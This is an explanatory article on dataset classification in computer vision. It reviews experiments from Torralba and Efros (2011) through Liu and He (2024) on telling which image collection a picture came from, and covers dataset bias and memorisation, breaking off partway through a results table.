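# Dataset classification: can a model tell which image collection a picture came from?

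## What does it mean to classify images by their dataset?

Dataset classification, also called "Name That Dataset", is a machine-learning task in which a model receives a single image and predicts which of several datasets it came from. Each dataset is a collection of images that researchers have gathered to train or test computer vision systems, and the large ones hold millions or billions of images. Researchers use the task to find out how much these collections differ from one another. It has little practical use in itself, since whoever holds the images usually knows where they came from.

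Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, tested whether a network could tell which of three large collections, YFCC, CC and DataComp, an image came from. It named the right one for 84.7% of the test images, where blind guessing gives 33.3%. If all three were fair samples of the same visual world, a single picture would hold no clue to its origin. The makers of large modern collections wanted breadth, so the collections might be expected to differ little. Thomee, Elizalde and colleagues (2015), in *YFCC100M*, describe their hundred million photos and videos from the sharing site Flickr as "comprehensive and representative of real world photography", and other teams have assembled general-purpose collections from the open web.

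Researchers call such differences "dataset bias". Bias here means a difference between collections, so finding it requires at least two. The term can mislead because in everyday use a biased dataset is one that carries social prejudice, for example by showing women mostly in kitchens. A single collection can have that kind of bias. Liu and He give the example of a collection of indoor furniture, which is mostly free of social bias but extremely unrepresentative of the world. Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) make the same distinction in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, and add that the two meanings are related.

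### The procedure

The experimenter draws the same number of images at random from each of K datasets and labels each image with the name of its dataset. The task doesn't use captions, file names or the names of objects in the picture. For their three-way task, Liu and He drew a million training images and another 10,000 test images from each dataset, for totals of three million and 30,000.

A neural network then learns from the training images. It takes a grid of pixels as input and outputs K scores, one per dataset. After each batch of images, training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the correct dataset would score slightly higher. The default network in these experiments, ConvNeXt-Tiny, has 27 million parameters.

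The network takes images of a fixed size, so each image must first be resized or cropped. At test time, Liu and He scale each image until its shorter side measures 256 pixels, then cut a square of 224 by 224 pixels from the centre. In training, they take the squares from random positions. The network therefore never receives an image's native resolution, the size in pixels at which its dataset stores it, as a number. Liu and He conclude that the network cannot directly exploit differences in size or shape between the datasets. It could still exploit differences in size indirectly, because resizing alters the pixels in ways that depend on the image's original size.

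The test uses held-out images, which are excluded from training. A network with millions of parameters can memorise many training images and their labels, so classifying those correctly would prove nothing about the datasets in general. Only a regularity that runs through a dataset can help the network classify held-out images. Any such regularity is a signature of the dataset.

The network also has to classify the held-out images one at a time, which makes the task harder than it may sound. If one dataset had 60% outdoor scenes and another had 40%, someone who saw a hundred pictures from the same source could nearly always identify it by counting the outdoor scenes. With a single picture, the best rule is to guess the first dataset if the scene is outdoors and the second if it is not, which is right only 60% of the time. A difference that is obvious across a whole collection may therefore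 help very little in classifying a single image.

Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, write the task down formally. A classifier g takes an image X and returns a number from 1 to K. If D is the dataset the image really came from, the accuracy is

α = P(g(X) = D),

the probability that the answer and the true source agree. The yardstick for α is the chance level, the accuracy of blind guessing. With K equally large classes it is 1/K: 50% for two datasets, 33.3% for three and 16.7% for six. Of the 30,000 test images in Liu and He's three-way task, a guesser would get about 10,000 right, and the network got about 25,400. The equal samples are what make 1/K the correct yardstick. If one dataset supplied nine tenths of the test images, a program that always gave that dataset's name would score 90% without looking at a single pixel.

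### The six collections

Liu and He wanted the task to be hard, so they chose large, general datasets and left out collections of, say, flowers or city streets. They also required that researchers had built or used each dataset for pretraining, which means training a network on a large and varied set of data so that others can later adapt it to particular jobs. Six collections met these conditions. They differ in where the images came from and which images their makers discarded.

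**YFCC** holds about 99.2 million photos that Flickr users uploaded between 2004 and 2014 under Creative Commons licences, which permit reuse. Thomee and colleagues filtered very little. They left out pictures that users had marked as "screenshot" or "other", included as many photos with a recorded location as they could, and drew the rest at random. They compared YFCC with a random sample of public Flickr uploads from the same years and found the mix of subjects, cameras, dates and countries almost identical, except that YFCC had a larger share of photos from professional-style cameras. YFCC is therefore a good sample of Flickr, but the comparison could not show whether Flickr is a good sample of the visual world.

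**CC** is short for Conceptual 12M, a set of 12.4 million web images with their alt-text, the description a web page provides for people who cannot see an image. In *Conceptual 12M*, Changpinyo, Sharma and colleagues (2021) set out to cover a wide range of visual concepts, including rare ones. They accepted only JPEG images larger than 400 pixels, with the longer side at most 2.5 times the shorter, and removed pornography. The alt-text had to be 3 to 256 words long and contain a noun. They also filtered the pairs by comparing the text with tags that an image-recognition service had produced for the image.

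**LAION** and **DataComp** both start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and both depend on CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts. CLIP contains a visual encoder, a pretrained network that turns an image into a list of numbers, called its features, for use in other tasks. A second network does the same for text. Training made the two lists similar for matching images and texts. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), a case study of CLIP filtering, explains that the makers of both datasets computed the two lists for every image and its alt-text, measured their cosine similarity (1 if the lists point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated), and kept only the pairs with high similarity.

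To build LAION-5B, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) dropped English pairs with a similarity below 0.28 and pairs in other languages below 0.26. This removed about 90% of some 50 billion candidates. Liu and He's list includes the English portion of the remainder, which has 2.3 billion pairs. The organisation behind LAION later released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after links to suspected child abuse material were found in the original, according to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025).

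Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) built DataComp in more stages. They extracted image links and alt-text from web snapshots from 2014 to 2022 and downloaded about 16.8 billion images. They then removed unsafe material and near-copies of images from standard test sets, and blurred faces, which left a pool of 12.8 billion image-text pairs. From this pool they selected 1.4 billion pairs for the final dataset, DataComp-1B. Each pair had to be in the top 30% by CLIP score, and its image had to fall into a group that CLIP's features place close to images from ImageNet, an older collection.

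**WIT** comes from Wikipedia and is unrelated to a private OpenAI dataset of the same name. In *WIT*, Srinivasan, Raman and colleagues (2021) collected 11.5 million images from articles in 108 languages. Each image had to measure at least 100 pixels on both sides and have a licence that allows research. They removed generic pictures such as location maps and tiny icons, and sharply reduced the number of flags, logos and other images that recur on many pages.

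**ImageNet** is the only one of the six that began with a list of things to find. Its 14.2 million images are sorted into 21,841 categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) how the makers typed the names of each category into several image search engines, in English and in translation, and then paid online workers to confirm that each picture matched its category.

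The six datasets are not independent. LAION and DataComp share an archive and a filter, and ImageNet served as a template for DataComp. None of these names refers to an entirely fixed set of files, either. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), an audit of the DataComp pool, notes that the pool's makers published a table of web addresses with text and technical details, and left users to download the images. Links stop working over time, so two laboratories that download the same dataset in different years can end up with different images.

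### Content differences and low-level signatures

Signatures fall into two broad kinds. One is a difference in content, which means the objects, scenes, people and composition that the images show. For example, anybody can tell whether a loose page came from a family album or a furniture catalogue, because the album is full of birthdays and beaches and the catalogue is full of sofas on a white background. Papers on the subject usually call this "semantic bias", which Saleknia and Sabokrou define as the degree to which images from different collections can be told apart by their high-level visual content alone.

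A low-level signature comes from the camera, or from the compression, resizing or colour handling that an image went through on its way into the dataset. For example, a messaging app that shrinks and compresses a holiday photo changes pixels all over the picture. JPEG compression rounds off fine detail in small square blocks, and shrinking replaces groups of neighbouring pixels with weighted averages. People seldom notice these changes, but a network that takes in every pixel value may detect them. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) separate the marks of processing, such as JPEG compression, from the marks of acquisition, such as the camera model. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) uses the same division, with sharpening and resizing as processing, and exposure and lens opening as acquisition. Either kind of mark is a metadata trace if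 it is in the pixels themselves, where it remains even after the file's written tags are deleted.

Image collections can differ sharply in native resolution for reasons unrelated to what the images show. *i1* (2026) reports the image sizes in an image generator's training data. In its copy of YFCC, none of the 98 million images had a shorter side of at least 512 pixels, while about 98% did in Megalith, another collection of real images.

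Saleknia and Sabokrou express the distinction by treating an image as a pair (S, N), where S is the content and N, for "nuisance", is everything else. The best possible classifier uses both and picks the dataset i with the largest p_i(s, n), the probability of that combination in dataset i. A classifier of content alone would use p_i(s), the probability of the content regardless of the nuisance. Suppose two datasets contain exactly the same mix of subjects, but the files in one are heavily compressed and those in the other hardly at all. A classifier of content alone would score 50%, the chance level, while one that could also use the compression marks could reach 100%. Nobody can build the content-only classifier exactly, because S and N are mixed together in the same pixels.

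Some features of an image belong to both its processing and its content. For example, a processing step blurred the faces in DataComp's pool, which also changed what the pictures show.

Low-level signatures cause trouble when they become shortcuts. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more demanding conditions. Suppose a network has to learn to tell cats from dogs, and all the cat pictures come from a website that compresses its files heavily. The rule "heavily compressed means cat" would work very well on held-out pictures from the same sources but would be useless on a cat photographed with a phone. In dataset classification, the compression would be good evidence, because the network's task is to identify the source.

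Researchers use a linear probe to check whether a visual encoder's features contain such information. They freeze the encoder's parameters, run labelled images through it, and train a simple classifier on the resulting features. The classifier computes one weighted sum of the features per class and picks the class with the largest sum. This probe can compute little by itself, so if it predicts the dataset or camera of held-out images well above chance, the information was already in the encoder's features, whether or not anyone had trained the encoder to extract it.

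## What did the 2011 "Name That Dataset" experiment find?

Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, introduced dataset classification as a game for fellow researchers, then trained a program to play it. Computer vision teams at the time competed for the best scores on a handful of well-known image datasets. Researchers usually built each new dataset in reaction to the faults of earlier ones, for example by replacing objects on plain backgrounds with cluttered scenes. Torralba and Efros suspected that the new datasets had much the same biases in a different form, and that high scores on them were weak evidence of real-world performance.

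In the game, players saw three images from each of 12 datasets and had to match them to the dataset names. Most people in Torralba's and Efros's laboratories got more than 75% right, and Lana Lazebnik won with a perfect score when the game was played at a computer vision conference that year. The scores show that experts knew the typical look of these datasets. They cannot be compared with the program's accuracy on single images drawn at random, because players saw three images per dataset, chosen from those that were easiest for the trained program to classify.

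### The design

Most of the 12 datasets were much smaller and more specialised than the web collections that Liu and He used in 2024. COIL-100 showed a hundred household objects on a black background, and UIUC contained cars. Corel and 15 Scenes were professional collections. Caltech-101 and Caltech-256 mostly had one object per picture. Researchers had collected MSRC and LabelMe themselves, and those pictures showed complex scenes with many objects. PASCAL VOC 2007 came from an annual object recognition competition. Tiny Images, ImageNet and SUN09 were very large sets gathered from the internet.

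Torralba and Efros drew 1,000 random images from the training portion of each dataset and tested on 300 random images from each test portion. They repeated the test 20 times.

Programs of that period seldom learned directly from pixels. Researchers instead designed a descriptor, a fixed procedure that turns an image into a list of numbers, and trained a classifier on those numbers. Torralba and Efros tried four:

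- a greyscale thumbnail of 32 by 32 pixels, which gives 1,024 brightness values
- the same thumbnail in colour
- gist, which summarises the overall layout of a scene
- a bag of visual words, which sorts small patches of the image into a fixed set of types according to the directions of the edges in them, and counts the patches of each type

The classifier was a linear support vector machine. Like the linear probe described above, it computes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives. A total above a threshold means "yes" and a total below it means "no". If each image is a point in space, the threshold forms a flat boundary between the two groups. Many boundaries may separate the training images about equally well, and a support vector machine picks the one farthest from the nearest images on either side. It can accept some images on the wrong side, at a penalty.

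One such machine can separate only two groups, so Torralba and Efros trained 12. Each learned to tell one dataset from the other 11, and the program assigned each image to the dataset whose machine gave the highest score.

### The result

The best descriptor classified 39% of the 3,600 test images correctly, compared with about 8% (1 in 12) expected by chance. Accuracy was still rising at the largest training size, with no sign of levelling off, so 39% was not the highest accuracy a classifier could reach on these datasets.

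Torralba and Efros recorded the results in a confusion matrix, a grid that shows how often the program gave each answer for images from each dataset. The program often confused datasets of whole scenes with one another, and datasets of single objects with one another. It especially mixed up Caltech-101 and Caltech-256, as expected, since both came from the same university. COIL-100 and UIUC did not fit this grouping, COIL-100 because its makers had photographed it in a laboratory and UIUC because its test images differed from its training images. Even so, correct answers stood out clearly, and Torralba and Efros concluded that each dataset has its own identifiable "signature".

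Much of this is unsurprising. A simple program can tell a mug on a black background from a city street, and Torralba and Efros acknowledged that the datasets' makers had different goals. Some collected urban scenes and others rural ones, and some used professional photographs and others amateur snapshots.

### The control with cropped cars

To test whether differences in subject fully explained the results, Torralba and Efros repeated the test using only pictures of cars. They cropped the cars from five datasets that already had boxes drawn around them (PASCAL, ImageNet, SUN09, LabelMe and Caltech-101). Accuracy was 61%, against a chance level of 20%.

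This result rules out the explanation that the program recognised datasets only by which objects and scenes they contained, because every cut-out showed a car and most of the surrounding scene was gone. Torralba and Efros looked at the cars that were easiest for the program to place and saw that the datasets presented cars differently. Caltech-101 had mostly side views, ImageNet had many racing cars, and PASCAL had cars from unusual angles. The cars in SUN09 and LabelMe looked alike, except that small objects often blocked the view of those in LabelMe.

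The control does not rule out low-level signatures. A cut-out keeps the compression marks of the image it came from, and a car cut from a wide street scene usually has fewer pixels than a car that fills the frame. Torralba and Efros ran no test that separated such traces from viewpoint or type of car. *A Testbed for Cross-Dataset Analysis* (Tommasi, Tuytelaars and Caputo, 2014) reports that the Caltech-256 team had already warned in 2007 that a program might learn a dataset's characteristic image size instead of the features of the objects.

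### Training on one dataset and testing on another

To test whether a dataset's signature affects programs trained for useful tasks, Torralba and Efros measured cross-dataset generalization on six datasets in which people had marked both cars and persons. The classification task was to find the images that contained a car, and the detection task was to find the cars within the images. For classification, they trained on 500 images with a car and 2,000 without, and tested on 50 with and 1,000 without.

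They scored the programs by average precision. Each program ranks all test images from most to least likely to contain a car. The precision at each car image is the share of images ranked up to and including it that contain a car, and average precision is the mean of these shares. If there are three car images and the program ranks them first, second and fifth, the precisions are 1/1, 2/2 and 3/5, and the average precision is 0.87, or 87 on a scale of 100. A perfect ranking scores 100, and a random ranking of 1,050 images that include 50 car images scores about 5.

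Results for car classification were as follows.

| Training dataset | Tested on the same dataset | Average over the other five |
|---|---|---|
| SUN09 | 28.2 | 19.8 |
| LabelMe | 34.0 | 24.5 |
| PASCAL | 35.2 | 32.6 |
| ImageNet | 57.4 | 34.4 |
| Caltech-101 | 96.9 | 26.7 |
| MSRC | 68.4 | 26.8 |
| Average | 53.4 | 27.5 |

Average precision fell by about half, from 53.4 to 27.5, when the test images came from a different dataset. The individual rows reflect both the change of dataset and differences in how hard the test sets are. A program trained on Caltech-101 loses so much partly because the Caltech-101 test is very easy and the other tests are harder. Conversely, programs trained on PASCAL or ImageNet to find images of people did better, on average, on the other datasets than on their own. The averages in the bottom row don't have this problem because each test set counts equally in both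 columns.

The other tasks gave similar results. Car detection fell from 72.4 to 44.8, person classification from 43.7 to 23.4, and person detection from 71.1 to 45.6. Torralba and Efros remarked that a drop as large as the one in car classification would make the winner of the PASCAL competition one of the worst entries. The problem persists with newer methods. Liu and He found in 2024 that pretraining on a dataset still gave the best results on that same dataset.

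### Four causes of bias

Programs transferred so badly between these datasets even though most of them came from the same source, the internet. Torralba and Efros named four likely causes.

**Selection bias** arises when a dataset's makers favour certain kinds of images, such as street scenes, nature scenes or the results of keyword searches. Pictures on the internet are already a skewed sample, because people take many of them on holiday. The two authors' slides, reused in the University of Washington seminar *CSE 590V* (2011), illustrate this with pictures of Paris from Flickr and Google Street View.

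**Capture bias** comes from how people photograph things. They nearly always put the object in the centre of the picture. In a Google image search for "mug", almost all the mugs had their handle on the right.

**Category or label bias** arises because people define categories differently. For example, one person might label a patch of ground "grass" and another "lawn", or the same object might be a "painting" to one and a "picture" to another. Images that look the same can then have different labels in two datasets.

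**Negative set bias** concerns the images that do not contain the object. A program that learns to recognise cars also learns from images without cars, which represent the rest of the world. Torralba and Efros gave the example of boats. Nearly all pictures of boats show water, so a program could succeed by recognising the water. To prevent this, the dataset would need many pictures of rivers, lakes and seas without boats.

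Torralba and Efros tested only the last of these causes separately. They trained a car detector on each dataset as before and tested it on cars from that same dataset, but drew the negative examples from all six datasets. They kept the number of negatives the same so that chance alone would not make the test harder. Average precision fell from 67.6 to 53.8 for SUN09, from 62.4 to 51.3 for LabelMe and from 56.3 to 47.1 for PASCAL. These detectors evidently mistook unfamiliar things from other datasets for cars. ImageNet's score rose slightly, which Torralba and Efros attributed to the variety of its own negatives. Caltech-101's score did not change and MSRC's fell only a little, probably because their cars were so easy to find.

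Selection bias and capture bias can help explain both the 39% accuracy at naming datasets and the poor transfer between them. Label bias and negative set bias are less directly related to naming accuracy, because they concern how a program learns to recognise an object from a dataset. High naming accuracy therefore does not by itself predict how much worse a car detector will perform on a dataset it wasn't trained on.

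### The "market value" of an image

Since labelled images were scarce, a team short of training data might want to borrow from another dataset. Torralba and Efros worked out how much such borrowed images were worth. They trained car detectors on growing numbers of examples from each dataset and plotted the scores on a given test. Examples from another dataset nearly always gave a lower curve, so it took more of them to reach the same score. The sample value α expresses the exchange rate:

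score with n examples from the test's own dataset = score with n/α examples from the other dataset.

On the PASCAL test, α for LabelMe was 0.26, so a LabelMe car was worth about a quarter of a PASCAL car. PASCAL supplied 1,250 cars. Because scores rise only slowly with more data, Torralba and Efros assumed that a modest improvement to a PASCAL detector, perhaps 10 points of average precision, would take ten times as many cars, or 12,500. The equivalent number of LabelMe cars is 12,500 / 0.26, or about 48,100, which they rounded up to 50,000.

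Every exchange rate between different datasets was below 1. The highest was 0.91, for SUN09 cars on the LabelMe test, and cars from the other datasets had a rate of 0 on the Caltech-101 test. Torralba and Efros judged that the datasets of the day were "better than nothing, but not by much" as training data for the real world. That judgment goes a little beyond their evidence, because all their tests used images from existing datasets.

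They knew of this limit. Measuring a dataset's bias properly would require comparing it with the visual world, but any sample of that world would be another dataset with its own biases.

### Datasets or algorithms?

Torralba and Efros also doubted that the datasets were the only problem. The algorithms might have been bad, learning quirks of the training images that a better method would ignore. People grow up seeing a small, biased part of the world and still learn to recognise things elsewhere. On the other hand, if a dataset shows only racing cars from behind, no reasonable algorithm will conclude that a family saloon seen from the side is also a car. The experiments could not settle the matter because they used only the standard methods of the time, and no better method was available for comparison.

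The two authors were more definite about individual datasets, and thought Caltech-101 should have been retired long before. Jean Ponce, Torralba and others had complained in *Dataset Issues in Object Recognition* (2006) that the dataset's objects were centred in the image, in stereotypical poses and with little clutter. MSRC also did badly. PASCAL, ImageNet and SUN09 did better, and the University of Washington seminar slides list the trend towards larger datasets as a reason for optimism.

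Torralba and Efros recommended that anyone building a new dataset run it through the same tests before release. To reduce selection bias, they suggested using several search engines in several countries or, better still, starting from a large pool of unlabelled images and paying people to label them. To reduce capture bias, a builder could mirror the images, shift them slightly or crop them in different ways, although mirroring reverses any text. To improve the negative set, a builder could add images from other datasets, or run standard algorithms over a huge unlabelled collection to find images that they misclassify as the object. The drawback of the second method is that it makes the dataset especially hard for those same algorithms. They offered no remedy for label bias.

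### Separating the bias from the object

In 2012, Khosla, Zhou and colleagues, in *Undoing the Damage of Dataset Bias*, tried to correct for bias during training. Torralba and Efros were among the authors. They assumed that every dataset is a skewed sample of one visual world, so that a classifier for cars could be split into a part that holds everywhere and a correction for each dataset:

wᵢ = w + Δᵢ

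Here w is a list of weights shared by all datasets, Δᵢ is the bias vector of dataset i, and wᵢ is the resulting classifier for that dataset. Training penalises the errors w makes on images from all datasets and the errors each wᵢ makes on images from its own dataset. A further penalty keeps the bias vectors small. If that penalty is very large, the vectors shrink to zero and all datasets share one classifier, whereas with no penalty nothing ties the dataset classifiers to the shared weights. The classifier for a new dataset is w alone, without a bias vector.

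Khosla and colleagues tested this on PASCAL, LabelMe, Caltech-101 and SUN09 with five kinds of object: birds, cars, chairs, dogs and people. They trained on three datasets, tested on the fourth, and compared the shared weights w with an ordinary support vector machine trained on the same three datasets pooled. The shared weights did better in 24 of 25 comparisons, with an average gain of 2.8% in average precision. In detection the gain was only 0.7%. These gains are small compared with the losses Torralba and Efros had measured.

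Their experiments also showed that pooling datasets can hurt performance. An ordinary classifier trained on all four datasets together averaged 69.9 at car classification. Four separate classifiers, each trained and tested on a single dataset, averaged 74.3, although each had seen far fewer images.

The bias vectors worked as dataset classifiers, although nobody had trained them for that. Khosla and colleagues took equal numbers of car images from the four datasets and ranked them with each bias vector. A random ranking would score about 0.25. The Caltech-101 vector scored 0.73 for Caltech-101 images, and the SUN09 vector scored 0.59 for SUN09 images. Across cars and people, a dataset's own vector was the best at picking out its images in seven of eight cases. The exception was people in SUN09, where the LabelMe vector did slightly better. The parts of the image that counted most were the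 sky for cars in SUN09, streets and buildings for LabelMe, and the centre of the picture for Caltech-101. This supports the view that differences in content made up at least part of the signatures.

### The same test with neural-network features

Soon afterwards, neural networks displaced hand-made descriptors, and some researchers hoped that the new features would also solve the problem of bias. Tommasi, Patricia and colleagues (2015) tested this in *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias*. They took a network that had learned to recognise a thousand kinds of object in ImageNet and, without training it further, used the 4,096 outputs of one of its inner layers to describe each image. They compared this with a hand-made bag of visual words.

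A later study repeated the experiment with 12 datasets, about half of them the same as in 2011. It used 1,000 training images from each, 300 test images and 10 repeats. The classifier, again a linear support vector machine, identified the datasets much more accurately using features from a neural network than using hand-designed features. With either type of feature, it easily recognised three datasets whose images came largely from laboratories or offices. The neural features improved its results on PASCAL, SUN and two other collections. It had the most trouble with Caltech-256, ImageNet and Bing, a set of unfiltered image search results, but confused these three less often with the neural features.

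A second version of the game controlled for subject across more kinds of object than the cropped-car version. Tommasi and colleagues took 40 kinds of object found in all four of Bing, Caltech-256, ImageNet and SUN, and used the same number of images of each kind from each dataset, so the classifier could not rely on one dataset having more dogs or bottles. The neural features again gave the higher accuracy. The datasets still differed in background and pose, and possibly in file processing. For example, white backgrounds are common in Caltech-256.

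Whether better features transferred better depends on how one measures the loss in accuracy. With the hand-made description, a classifier trained to recognise the 40 objects in Caltech-256 got 25.2% right on Caltech-256 and an average of 12.2% on ImageNet and SUN. With neural features it got 73.2% and 38.1%. The relative loss shrank slightly, from 52% to 48%, while the gap grew from 13 percentage points to 35. Tommasi and colleagues preferred a measure based on the gap, because a relative loss doesn't show how accurate the classifier was to begin with, and by that measure the bias had grown. But for someone who only wants to recognise objects in a new dataset, the neural features are better, with 38.1% right instead of 12.2%.

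Further training did not close the gap. After the whole network was fine-tuned on Caltech-256, it reached 86.4% there but only 25.7% on SUN. Negative set bias also persisted. A cow classifier trained on a Microsoft photo collection had an average precision of 14.1 on PASCAL. This rose to 69.4 when the test kept the PASCAL cows but took its images without cows from the Microsoft collection. The classifier could recognise many of the PASCAL cows, but it confused them with other things in PASCAL that it had never learned to reject.

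Tommasi and colleagues also tried the method of Khosla and colleagues on neural features. The method had helped in most cases with hand-designed features, but with neural features an ordinary classifier trained on all the pooled images usually did better. They suggested that neural features capture so much detail that images of the same object from different datasets have less in common, which leaves less for the method's shared weights to learn.

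## How well do modern networks identify web-scale datasets, and do they memorise them?

At the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations, Liu and He presented a repeat of the 2011 test on six large web collections, using networks that learned their own features from the pixels. They trained each network for the usual length of training on ImageNet-1K, a standard benchmark made up of a thousand ImageNet categories, so in the three-way task the network processed each of the three million training images about 130 times. To speed up loading, they first shrank any image whose shorter side was over 500 pixels until that side measured 500, which they found had little effect on accuracy.

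### Accuracy across combinations of datasets

The 84.7% accuracy was for the combination of YFCC, CC and DataComp, known as YCD. Liu and He also trained a network on each of the other 19 combinations of three datasets. Chance accuracy is 33.3% for all 20.

| Datasets | Accuracy (%) | Datasets | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| YFCC, CC, ImageNet | 92.7 | YFCC, CC, DataComp | 84.7 |
| YFCC, LAION, ImageNet | 91.9 | CC, WIT, LAION | 84.3 |
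| CC, WIT, ImageNet | 91.3 | CC, LAION, ImageNet | 84.1 |
| WIT, LAION, ImageNet | 90.7 | YFCC, CC, WIT | 83.9 |
| YFCC, DataComp, ImageNet | 90.2 | CC, DataComp, WIT | 83.6 |
| DataComp, WIT, ImageNet | 88.9 | CC, DataComp, ImageNet | 82.8 |
| YFCC, WIT, ImageNet | 86.7 | YFCC, DataComp, LAION | 72.1 |
| YFCC, WIT, LAION | 86.6 | DataComp, WIT, LAION | 71.5 |
| YFCC, DataComp, WIT | 85.8 | DataComp, LAION, ImageNet | 68.2 |
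| YFCC, CC, LAION | 85.0 | CC, DataComp, LAION | 62.8 |

Sixteen of the 20 networks scored above 80%. The other four all had to separate DataComp from LAION, which Liu and He think are hard to tell apart, probably because both draw on Common Crawl and use a CLIP filter. If the two were indistinguishable, a network that always recognised the third dataset would score 66.7%, and the four scores are close to that. The lowest score, 62.8%, came when the third dataset was CC, which also consists of web images with alt-text and so was probably harder to recognise than YFCC or WIT.

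All seven of the easiest sets include ImageNet. A plausible reason is that its makers searched for pictures of named things, while the other collections took what people had uploaded or published. ImageNet's files may also have been processed in a distinctive way, and we can't tell which explanation is right from the accuracies alone.

Adding datasets usually makes the task harder. With WIT added to YCD, accuracy was 79.1%, where chance was 25%. Adding LAION as a fifth dataset reduced accuracy to 67.4%, since the network now had to separate LAION from DataComp. Adding ImageNet as a sixth raised it slightly to 69.2%, even though chance fell to 16.7%, evidently because ImageNet was easy to recognise.

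Liu and He also tested a pair of datasets that ought to be nearly identical. ImageNetV2 is a set of test images whose makers tried to follow the exact procedure that had produced the test images of ImageNet-1K. A network trained on only 8,000 images from each told the two apart with 81.8% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Small departures from the same procedure can therefore be enough for high accuracy, even when two datasets share a purpose and rules for choosing images.

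### Older and smaller networks

The result hardly depends on the design of the network. On YCD, Liu and He compared five designs published between 2012 and 2022:

- AlexNet, which started the rapid spread of neural networks in computer vision, scored 77.8%
- VGG-16 scored 83.5%
- ResNet-50 scored 83.8%
- ViT-S, a small vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and relates them to one another, scored 82.4%
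- ConvNeXt-Tiny scored 84.7%

VGG-16 lacks most of the techniques that made later networks better at recognising objects, yet it came within about one percentage point of ConvNeXt-Tiny. These scores are not directly comparable with the 39% from 2011, because that test used 12 datasets and far fewer training images.

Accuracy depended more on a model's size than on its design, but even a very small model did well. Liu and He varied the width and depth of ConvNeXt, and a version with only 7,000 parameters, compared with about 25 million in ResNet-50, reached 72.4% accuracy. Larger models were more accurate, but the gains shrank as size increased.

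Zeng and colleagues repeated the YCD test with about a quarter of the training and got similar results. ConvNeXt-Tiny averaged 82.0% over three repeats with fresh samples of images. When they compared designs, a ConvNeXt with 4.8 million parameters scored 79.9%, one with 15 million scored 81.2%, and ResNet-34, with 21.3 million, scored 81.6%.

If such a small network can do the task fairly well, a simple computation must solve at least part of it. That computation might still use content, since a plain white background is easy to detect and is a clue to what the picture shows. Saleknia and Sabokrou, however, found it suspicious that such a small network did so much better than people on a task that supposedly required understanding images.

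### How well people do

For the comparison with people, Liu and He asked 20 volunteers to name the source of 100 YCD images each. All were researchers with a background in machine learning, and 14 had worked in computer vision. They could browse the labelled training images while deciding on each answer, and they had no time limit.

The volunteers' mean accuracy was 45.4% and their median was 44%. Eleven scored between 40% and 45%, seven between 45% and 50%, and two above 50%. The differences between individuals mean little, because luck typically moves a score on a 100-image test by about five percentage points. The mean is much more reliable because it is based on 2,000 answers, and it is clearly above the 33.3% expected from guessing. Volunteers with computer vision experience did no better on average than the rest.

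Fifteen of the 20 participants called the task difficult, and nobody called it easy. Before revealing the result, Liu and He also asked the 14 computer vision researchers what accuracy they expected from a neural network. Two said 60%, six said 80%, one said 90%, and five gave no answer. Most of those who answered came close to the true figure, even though they had found the task hard themselves.

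The participants then described the patterns they had relied on. For YFCC, six mentioned people, three mentioned scenery, and others mentioned weddings, sport and natural lighting. For CC, the cues included cartoons, clothing samples, furniture and explanatory text. For DataComp, three mentioned white backgrounds, and others mentioned single items, products, advertisements and lots of words.

Many of these cues are weak because they apply to more than one collection. Participants associated products, logos and cartoons with both CC and DataComp, and people with both YFCC and DataComp. A white background is better evidence, but only some images have one. Two participants also associated YFCC with high resolution, and one associated CC with low resolution.

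The network had an advantage over people because it had learned from three million labelled images, far more than anyone could browse. With 10,000 training images per dataset and no further help, the same type of network scored 43.2%, slightly below the human average. The study shows that people find the differences between the datasets hard to notice, even when they can look at examples. It does not show which differences the network uses, because people could miss a subtle difference in composition as easily as a trace of compression.

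### Memorisation or generalisation

Memorising training images does not help a network classify new ones, so an accuracy of 84.7% on held-out images is strong evidence against pure memorisation. However, if a collection contained many near-copies, such as a series of shots of the same wedding, a network could memorise one shot and then recognise another in the test set. This probably does not explain most of the result, because the network with 7,000 parameters still classified 72.4% of held-out images correctly, and it is too small to memorise them individually. At the usual 32 bits per parameter, it can store about 224,000 bits, while a list of the labels alone for three million images would take up about 4.8 million.

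Liu and He investigated the question by varying how hard the training images were to memorise. They changed the number of images and applied several kinds of data augmentation, which randomly alters each training image every time the network receives it. Random cropping cuts out a different part of the picture each time, and RandAug applies randomly chosen changes, such as to brightness or contrast. MixUp blends two images, and CutMix pastes a piece of one image into another. Both combine the labels in the same proportions as the images.

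The table shows the accuracy on held-out YCD images, in per cent.

| Augmentation | 10,000 images per dataset | 100,000 images per dataset | 1 million images per dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.2 | 71.9 | 76.8 |
| Random cropping | 66.1 | 74.5 | 84.2 |
| Random cropping and RandAug | 70.2 | 78.0 | 85.0 |
| Random cropping, RandAug, MixUp and CutMix | 72.4 | 80.1 | 84.7 |

Total training time was the same in every case, so with 10,000 images per dataset the network processed each image about 13,000 times. Without augmentation, the image was identical each time. These conditions are ideal for memorising, but they produced the lowest accuracy. More images and more augmentation both make memorising harder, and both raised accuracy, apart from a slight drop at the last step with a million images per dataset. The same happens in object recognition, and Liu and He conclude that the network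 learned patterns that carry over to new images.

They describe these patterns as semantic, but the experiment doesn't show that they are. More data helps a model learn any regularity, whether it is the presence of beaches or the effects of compression. Saleknia and Sabokrou attribute the gain to a better estimate of each dataset's typical resolutions.

### The control with random subsets

Liu and He tested how the network would behave if it could only memorise. They drew images at random from YFCC to create three artificial datasets that shared no images, so any differences between the datasets were due to chance. They then trained the network to tell the datasets apart. The table shows how many of its training images the network classified correctly.

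| Images per subset | Without augmentation | With augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 100% |
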